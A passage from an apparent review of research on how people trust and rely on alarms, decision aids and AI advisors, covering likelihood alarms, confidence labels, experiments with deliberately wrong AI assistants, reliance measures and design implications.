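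For the fault whose indicators were always accurate, people's sensitivity in deciding which signals to acknowledge was 0.92 with the three-state alarm and 0.47 with the two-state alarm, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the two-state alarm was uninformative. Each fault occurred on half of the occasions, and half of that alarm's signals were true, so a signal did not change the odds of a fault, and people could hardly have done better than chance. The three-state alarm was informative because its red signals were true 90% of the time and its warnings 10%.

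Diagnosis is a fairer comparison, because people could use the indicators. Diagnostic sensitivity was 0.97 with three-state alarms and 0.92 with two-state alarms. For the fault with the sometimes misleading indicators, it was 0.76 and 0.66. According to the abstract, participants also trusted the three-state alarms more, but the paper reports no trust ratings. It therefore shows an effect on behaviour but leaves open whether trust carried that effect.

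If three states are better than two, four might be better still. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, gave each of 60 people one of four systems in the chemical plant, with no opportunity to check. After practice, participants saw how many outputs of each kind had been right and wrong, so they knew the system's reliability from both experience and stated figures. The four systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones (d′ = 1.7) and differed only in where their thresholds were set.

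| System | PPV of each signal | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 0.43 | Answered some |
| Three-state | 0.29 and 0.88 | Answered some warnings, nearly all alarms |
| Four-state | 0.18, 0.50 and 0.88 | Ignored the weakest warnings, answered nearly all alarms |
| Binary, higher threshold | 0.69 | Answered all |

People who used the binary alarm with the higher threshold distinguished faulty containers from sound ones better than any other group and missed the fewest faults, although the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did. Its PPV implies that it missed about 8 of every 30 faults, compared with about 1 in 30 for the other systems. The four-state system gave better results than the low-threshold binary alarm, but the three-state system's results were not significantly better.

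How people used each system helps explain this result. Everyone with the stricter alarm made exactly the same numbers of misses and false alarms, as happens when people always follow the alarm. Following it produces about 82 correct decisions in 100. The best possible use of either likelihood system produces about the same number, but people had to find the right rule for each colour, and many did not. Performance suffered most with the low-threshold alarm. Someone who responds to a random 43% of its signals ends up with a joint d′ of about 0.5 and loses most of what the alarm could detect.

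Zirk and colleagues recorded each person's response rate, which the earlier Berlin experiment did not report. They count anyone who answered between 10% and 90% of signals as matching the odds, but a range that wide could include people using other strategies. They also cite a study from the same laboratory in which the share of people who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% at a PPV of 0.50 to 90% at a PPV of 0.90. Group averages between those PPVs therefore mix people who follow different strategies.

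The stricter alarm is the better choice only if a miss is about as bad as a needless response. A warning with a PPV of 0.29 is worth answering if a miss is at least about two and a half times as bad as a needless response, and one with a PPV of 0.18 if it is at least about four and a half times as bad. A likelihood alarm lets operators decide whether to answer such warnings, which the stricter alarm does not issue. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers who could be blamed for a missed event will adopt a stricter alarm, so they recommend a four-state alarm as a compromise. They did not measure trust, so the improvement in behaviour is no evidence for or against mediation by trust.

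### Confidence in a recommendation

Decision aids can state their reliability on the same two levels. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots dealing with in-flight icing, using an aid whose confidence in its own advice varied between high, variable and low. Some pilots saw an up-to-date graph of that confidence, while others knew only the aid's overall reliability. Pilots with the graph made more accurate decisions, according to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, a later article on decision support.

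Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, add that these pilots were less prone to follow the aid when it was wrong, but that many adopted the rule of always rejecting low-confidence advice. When there are two options, that rule makes sense only if low-confidence advice is wrong more often than it is right, and an aid can be unsure but still right more often than not. These accounts show that the pilots made better decisions, but not whether the graph changed their trust or just their knowledge of when to doubt the aid.

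Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment measured both trust and decisions. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, with an aid that recommended the right one 75% of the time. For about half the students, the aid labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They were accurately told in training that recommendations with these labels were right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. Students rated their trust after each block of 100 missions.

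The labels had no significant overall effect on how well students told right recommendations from wrong ones, or on trust, which averaged 2.57 on a five-point scale with labels and 2.44 without. But they did change what students did from one mission to the next. The last two columns give the rates, calculated from signal detection theory, that would have maximised correct decisions for someone with the students' average sensitivity (d′ = 1.98).

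| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Best rate of acceptance | Best rate of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 98% | 45% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 88% | 78% |

Students adjusted their responses in the right direction but too little, and kept second-guessing advice that was right nine times in ten. They also decided faster when the aid displayed high confidence.

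Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. Someone with the same sensitivity who always chose the best threshold would be right about 87% of the time without labels and about 89% with them. The students were right about 84% of the time without labels and about 85% with them. A display helps more when the aid's confidence varies more widely or when people have less ability of their own, and these students were already right 82% to 84% of the time in practice without any aid. Tatasciore and colleagues mention experiments by Bartlett and McCarley that also found no benefit, even when the aid gave its certainty as an exact percentage or as odds.

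This is a fairly clear case of a display affecting behaviour without a detectable effect on trust. One rating per 100 missions might have missed changes in trust from mission to mission, but the simpler explanation is that students used the stated odds. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports a similar pattern for AI systems, whose confidence signals seem to change when people depend on the system more than they raise or lower overall trust. Tatasciore and colleagues did not test whether trust mediated the effects of the labels, and the labels had no significant overall effect on trust or accuracy, so there was little effect to mediate.

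### Showing the reasoning as well

A system can also show how it reached its advice, which researchers call transparency. In one block, the aid showed the same students only how it weighted each vehicle's qualities, and in another it also showed its calculations and the factors it had used. A student who looked closely could see that the aid had left something out or got a figure wrong.

This display changed both trust and behaviour. Trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60, and d′, which measures how well students told right advice from wrong, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Students accepted 91% of the right advice, compared with 85% or 87% depending on whether they had the confidence labels. But they rejected only 73% of the wrong advice, compared with 72%, because they also became more inclined to agree, which largely offset their better discrimination.

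Tatasciore and colleagues did not test whether the rise in trust caused the greater inclination to agree. A display of correct calculations gives people evidence for the advice, which could make them both accept it and trust the aid more. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, so the order of cause and effect is unclear.

The second swarm experiment by Hussein and colleagues comes closer to separating the sources of trust. Higher trust based on reliability was associated with fewer rejections of wrong recommendations, while higher trust based on transparency was associated with more. A trust score that mixed the two equally might show no relation to these rejections, and researchers using it in a mediation analysis could wrongly conclude that trust had no influence on them. The published correlations do not show whether either kind of trust was a mediator.

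Hussein and colleagues conclude that a swarm must be transparent for people to take part in its decisions, especially when it is highly reliable. This is plausible, because people who see few errors have little reason to look for more. An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, suggests that transparency may not be enough. Participants learned the aid's reliability before each block of missions. Seeing the aid's reasoning helped them catch wrong advice when they knew its reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people who had just read that the aid was highly reliable did not examine its reasoning closely enough to find the mistakes.

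## What the findings mean for AI advisors and their design

An alarm has two or three signals, and an operator who has heard each of them often enough can learn how reliable it is. An AI advisor, by contrast, gives a new answer to every question. The same assistant may fix a spreadsheet formula, suggest a diagnosis and summarise a contract, and be right far more often about the formula than the diagnosis. Its answers can also include arguments, unlike an alarm's signals. And people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they may not notice when an answer is wrong.

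The distinction between compliance and reliance also fits an AI advisor less well. If an assistant answers only when asked, its user has no silence to rely on. The nearest equivalent is an answer without a warning, as when someone asks about combining two medicines and assumes the combination is safe because the assistant mentions no danger. Experiments on AI advisors have mostly measured whether people follow a recommendation, which is closer to compliance.

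*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges with AI assistants, each consisting of an answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw on screen. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. They may have checked other answers elsewhere, which a transcript would not show.

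### Assistants that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much an advisor's record matters when it can argue for its answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 and answered them again.

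The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one on which the student had very little confidence, 21% on average. The model always disagreed with the student on this question, and was right for about half of the students. Afterwards, students rated how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation.

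| Assistant's record | Followed on the final question | Would follow in a real situation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

The 37 students in the last row rated the assistant low just after most of them had changed their minds on its advice. Someone who started with no idea of the assistant's reliability and then saw it get four out of four answers wrong would put its chance of being right next time at about one in six. On a two-choice question, that person should have picked the answer the assistant didn't give.

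The gap between the rating and the behaviour is smaller than it looks. Students with so little confidence would often have changed their answers anyway, and Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%. With so few people, the true rate of following could plausibly be between 45% and 77%. A rating of 2.5 out of 7 also doesn't correspond to any particular rate of following. Students were rating what they would do in a real situation, whereas the quiz had no consequences. They could also judge the assistant's argument on its merits, whatever the assistant's record.

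The students' confidence in their own answers seems to have mattered a good deal. On the fourth question, which students had answered with high confidence, the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. Students then learned that it had been wrong again, which probably did not raise their trust, yet they followed it more on the fifth question, most likely because they doubted their own answers more. The same balance between trust and self-confidence influenced whether people switched on simpler aids.

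In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without learning the correct answers. They followed the always-right, half-right and always-wrong assistants on 90%, 88% and 89% of final questions. The assistant's record no longer had much total effect on behaviour, so there was little for trust to mediate. The students still estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the other two, so errors had some effect on perceived reliability.

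### What the argument adds

The third experiment, with 420 students, separated the effect of the argument from that of the recommendation. Some students talked to the assistant as before, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. Each student's final question was now one they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant or hint always gave the wrong answer.

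| | Followed, if right on the first four | Followed, if wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Conversations changed students' answers 42% of the time overall, and hints 17%. Yet students agreed more strongly that the conversational assistant had made errors than that the hints had. They also found the assistant more persuasive and likeable. Researchers could not have found this in an experiment with alarms, because two red lights with the same predictive value can't differ in persuasiveness.

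A good record made students follow the advice more often only when they had feedback. The increase was about the same for hints as for conversations on the researchers' main statistical test. Jones and colleagues suggest that students had simply learned whether the source's answers were a useful cue. This kind of learning resembles the habits that could explain responses in the Berlin chemical plant, and it doesn't require people to form an attitude towards the advisor.

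The fourth experiment fits mediation by trust better. It compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisors in 263 people who made decisions with feedback. They followed the AI system on 90% of final questions if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. People noticed the human advisors' errors but did not rate the more accurate ones as more reliable. So an advisor's record changed behaviour only for the AI system, where it also changed the reliability ratings.

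Trust would produce that pattern if it carried the effect of an advisor's record on how people respond, but the quality of the arguments could also produce it. People who had been told which answer to defend often explained even the right one badly, which could have lowered both the ratings they received and their influence. Jones and colleagues also collected the ratings at the end of each of the four experiments, so nobody can use them to test whether trust came before the response.

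Students in the first experiment could not tell why the always-wrong assistant was wrong. They agreed about equally that it had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead (5.9). The difference matters for trust in an advisor's purpose. An honest mistake about physics is little evidence that an advisor will be wrong about law, but an advisor instructed to mislead could be wrong about anything.

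These experiments probably overstate how readily people defer in ordinary use, because the model's advice was meant to persuade and students earned nothing for being right. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) suggests that advice may have less influence when people have something at stake in the decision.

### When ratings and behaviour agree

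In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that people who trusted an AI system more also followed it more. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system that predicted whether claims from fact-checking websites were true. Each person saw eight predictions, half of them wrong, and chose whether to use each one or do more research. The screen showed the system's certainty as a percentage, and participants could open the two documents it had based each prediction on. They filled in a trust questionnaire after the last claim.

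Trust correlated with use of the predictions at 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in use. This correlation is much higher than the average of about 0.16 in earlier research on automation, perhaps partly because the questionnaire covers intentions as well as beliefs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis by one of the researchers, describes the same scale as essentially a measure of subjective reliance. Participants also rated the system after deciding how often to use it, and may have inferred their trust from their own choices.

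The paper also reports negative correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and following within the three groups in the experiment. These conflict with the correlation of 0.425 across everyone. The groups hardly differed in how often they used the predictions, so the overall correlation should be close to the average of the three, which is −0.29. The paper gives exactly −0.29 as the correlation between trust and use of the documents, so the three figures probably belong to that analysis. If they do, the 0.425 is unaffected.

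A correlation of this size is compatible with the results of Jones and colleagues. People who gave higher ratings tended to follow the system more, but the correlation doesn't show whether anyone followed it the right amount, because it would have been about the same if every participant had accepted one more wrong prediction.

Self-reported trust was also broadly consistent with how often people followed advice in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which compared ways of deciding when an AI system should offer information. Agreement between trends is weaker evidence than a correlation across individuals, because anything that improves the advice could raise both trust and how often people follow it.

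### When a language model states its uncertainty

Language models can state their uncertainty in words, for instance by opening an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which such hedges made people less likely to follow wrong answers. Their own experiment tested more detailed explanations. One group saw the reasons the system was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. Another saw an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

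| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct predictions | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong predictions | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The differences between groups were not significant, and the groups did not differ in trust. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. The explanations may also have added little because participants had ready access to the documents.

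The displayed percentage did affect behaviour. People used 63% of predictions when the displayed certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. Each person saw both kinds and gave one trust rating at the end, so general trust in the system can't explain the difference. As with the confidence labels on the uncrewed-vehicle aid, people adjusted to each case. But the adjustment didn't help them here, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that predictions shown with high certainty were no more likely to be correct.

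Nor was the percentage the probability that the prediction was right. In one example, the system judged a claim false with 31% certainty. A reader who took that as a probability would conclude that the claim was more likely true. In fact the researchers calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divides its probability between "true" and "false". If certainty is one minus the entropy in bits, then for a verdict to which the model gives probability p,

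certainty = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Under this formula, a certainty of 31% means the model assigned its verdict a probability of about 0.81. That figure is useful to a reader only if verdicts with that probability are right about 81% of the time.

There is little evidence from elsewhere. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice. It lists showing the system's uncertainty among the measures that made no difference to how well people chose which advice to follow, but it bases this on a single experiment. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users made slightly more requests for support, relative to outright disagreement, when the model expressed uncertainty. Their data contain no trust ratings, and models may hedge on questions where users would query the answer anyway.

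### Distrusted but often used

People can also depend on an advisor for convenience even when they distrust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for about an hour each. The students thought aloud as they chose between human and AI explanations of electrical engineering.

Students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI systems, but used AI systems more. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teacher, whereas an AI system was private and available at two in the morning. One student thought AI systems were terrible at mathematics but still used them when nobody else was awake.

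Eight interviews can reveal a reason for using an advisor, but not how common that reason is. The researchers also relied on students' accounts of their habits and did not observe them studying. Consulting an advisor is also different from acting on its advice. Another student reported checking the AI system's answers in private, and a student who checks every answer may use the system daily without depending on its accuracy. Trust could have little influence on whether students ask the system a question and still affect whether they believe its answer.

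### How little experience teaches

Even regular users may struggle to work out how far they can depend on a good advisor, because it makes so few errors that they see little evidence of how good it is. If each answer is independently right with probability r, the chance of seeing no error in n answers is rⁿ. At 98% accuracy and 50 answers, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Advisor's accuracy | No error in 10 answers | In 50 answers | In 200 answers |
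|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

A user who has seen 50 correct answers in a row can be reasonably sure that the error rate is below about 6%, but can't tell whether it is 1% or 4%. That difference may matter a lot over thousands of decisions.

The table assumes that users notice every error. If they notice only one in four, the chance that 50 answers from the 98% advisor will seem flawless rises to 78%. Even with a 95% advisor, more than half of users would notice nothing wrong.

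An average also hides differences between questions. Suppose 95% of a user's questions are routine, and the advisor is right on 99.5% of those but only 70% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 98%. On average, 50 questions will include two or three of the harder ones, and the advisor will get fewer than one of those wrong. That is far too few for the user to learn that the advisor is wrong on 30% of the harder questions, which may well be the ones that matter most.

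Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model separates how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it seems. In this model, people judge trustworthiness from cues, and a cue improves their judgement only if it is relevant to the system's real quality, it is available to them, and they notice it and interpret it correctly. An AI advisor's record of errors is highly relevant, but it is mostly unavailable without feedback. People can always see whether the advisor's argument is fluent, but it can also argue fluently for a false answer.

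Users who never see an advisor's errors have no reason to trust it less. When advisors are accurate and people can't check their answers, differences in reliability may therefore have little effect on behaviour, whether through trust or anything else. This inference goes beyond the experiments, since Jones and colleagues compared records of 0%, 50% and 100%, not 95% and 99%.

### Separating good dependence from bad

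The overall rate at which people follow advice can't show whether they follow the right advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions researchers use for accepting too much advice, which can lead to different conclusions about the same data. On one definition, people accept too much if they accept advice more often than it is correct. Warren and colleagues' participants used 55% of predictions from a system that was right half the time, so they accepted slightly too much by this definition. On another, people accept too much if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The participants did not do this, as they used 73% of the correct predictions and only 36% of the wrong ones.

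The first of these tests is a poor guide because it rewards probability matching. A user who can't check an advisor's answers or do better alone should accept all of them.

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a more informative method, in which people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. The researcher looks only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Both names use "reliance" in the broad sense of dependence.

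In the invented example below, two people each make 100 two-choice decisions. Each is right 70 times before seeing the advice, and the advice is right 80 times. If the advice's errors are independent of each person's, the advice could correct each person 24 times and mislead them 14 times.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (24 chances) | 12 | 5 |
| Switched to wrong advice (14 chances) | 2 | 9 |
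| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 21% |
| Relative self-reliance | 86% | 36% |
| Final answers that agree with the advice | 76% | 76% |
| Final answers that are correct | 80% | 66% |

A and B have the same agreement rate, although the advice helped A and harmed B. An experimenter who measured only agreement might find that trust predicted it perfectly, yet not know whether more trust would improve or worsen decisions.

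These measures leave out cases in which the person and the advisor make the same mistake, where a warning might help most. Someone who becomes more willing to switch will raise one measure and lower the other, as the supervisors of the drone swarm did, so researchers should report both. Making people answer first may also change how they treat the advice. Raees and Papangelis list methods that force people to think for themselves among those that improved people's choices. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not carry over to doctors or engineers who use AI systems in their own field.

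### Whether to work on trust

Chancey and colleagues concluded from the flight simulator study that researchers should assess factors other than trust, because trust explained only some of what operators did. Hussein and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the drone swarm study. They argued that designers should calibrate people's trust to what the system can do, because trust predicted how much people depended on the swarm.

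The correlations put a rough limit on what calibration could achieve. If the relation between trust and behaviour were entirely causal, changing someone's trust by one standard deviation would change their dependence by about 0.16 standard deviations, based on the average correlation in earlier automation research, or about 0.43, based on Warren and colleagues' figure. This would be useful, but much of the variation in dependence would remain. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues also suggests a limit, since most students followed the always-wrong assistant despite their low opinion of it.

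Chancey and colleagues' advice seems the better starting point for AI advisors. A designer who sees people following wrong answers needs to know whether they trust the advisor too much, doubt themselves, find checking too slow or have nobody else to ask. Calibrating trust better would address only the first problem, though it can still help where people have a plainly mistaken opinion of a system. Hussein and colleagues are right that leaving trust out would miss part of the explanation.

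Evaluations should therefore record responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, and measure trust before the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Jones and colleagues could have done the latter by asking for a trust rating after the feedback on the fourth question. *Adjust for Trust* already records trust ratings between problems. Evaluations should also ask people how often they think the advisor is right and how confident they are in their own answer, because the effect of either could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of trust.

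### What to change in the advisor

Designers can tell users how likely each answer is to be right, instead of quoting an average. The support for this comes mostly from studies of alarms and simple decision aids, where people responded differently to signals with different predictive values. Warren and colleagues' participants likewise responded to a percentage, even though it gave no information about accuracy. Developers should therefore first check the percentages against known answers for each type of question. Researchers still have largely not tested whether well-calibrated percentages from a language model improve people's decisions, and the small gains from accurate labels on the uncrewed-vehicle aid are a reason not to expect too much.

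How readily an AI advisor raises a concern should depend, as it does for alarms, on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a harmful clause is much worse than making a lawyer read a harmless one, an assistant that reviews contracts should flag even unlikely problems. Most of its flags might then be false, so it should mark probable problems differently from merely possible ones, as a likelihood alarm does. These recommendations are inferred from alarm studies, and none of the experiments on AI advisors described here tested them.

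The evidence for making checks easier is more direct. As with alarms, a check is worth less when the output is more likely to be right. If an advisor is right 98% of the time and an error would cost €500, even a check that always reveals the truth is worth at most €10 of someone's time. As advisors improve, people will therefore keep making only very quick checks. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the documents were one click away on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. They report that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Those studies used different tasks, so convenience may not be the only reason for the gap.

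Explanations can make people less likely to check the evidence behind an answer. Participants who saw no explanation opened every document in 83% of cases, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Those who saw an explanation may have judged that it was enough. People who trusted the system more also used the documents less, much as operators with more trust in automation's performance looked less at the task it was monitoring. A designer who adds an explanation should therefore measure whether people still look at the evidence and whether they catch wrong answers.

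Finally, developers should withhold an advisor until it is reliable enough for the questions people will bring to it. In the Dalhousie experiments, people who started with an aid no better than chance did not come to trust it as it improved, though this may not hold for conversational advisors. With language models, the more immediate danger is that people defer too soon. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI system in their first conversation switched to its answer, before it had a track record.

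Suppose that people working alone answer 70% of two-choice questions correctly, and that when an advisor disagrees with them, they follow its answer 83% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the advisor's errors are independent of theirs, an advisor that is right 90% of the time will raise their accuracy to about 87%. An advisor that is right 60% of the time will lower it to about 62%, and without feedback they may never find out that it has made them less accurate.
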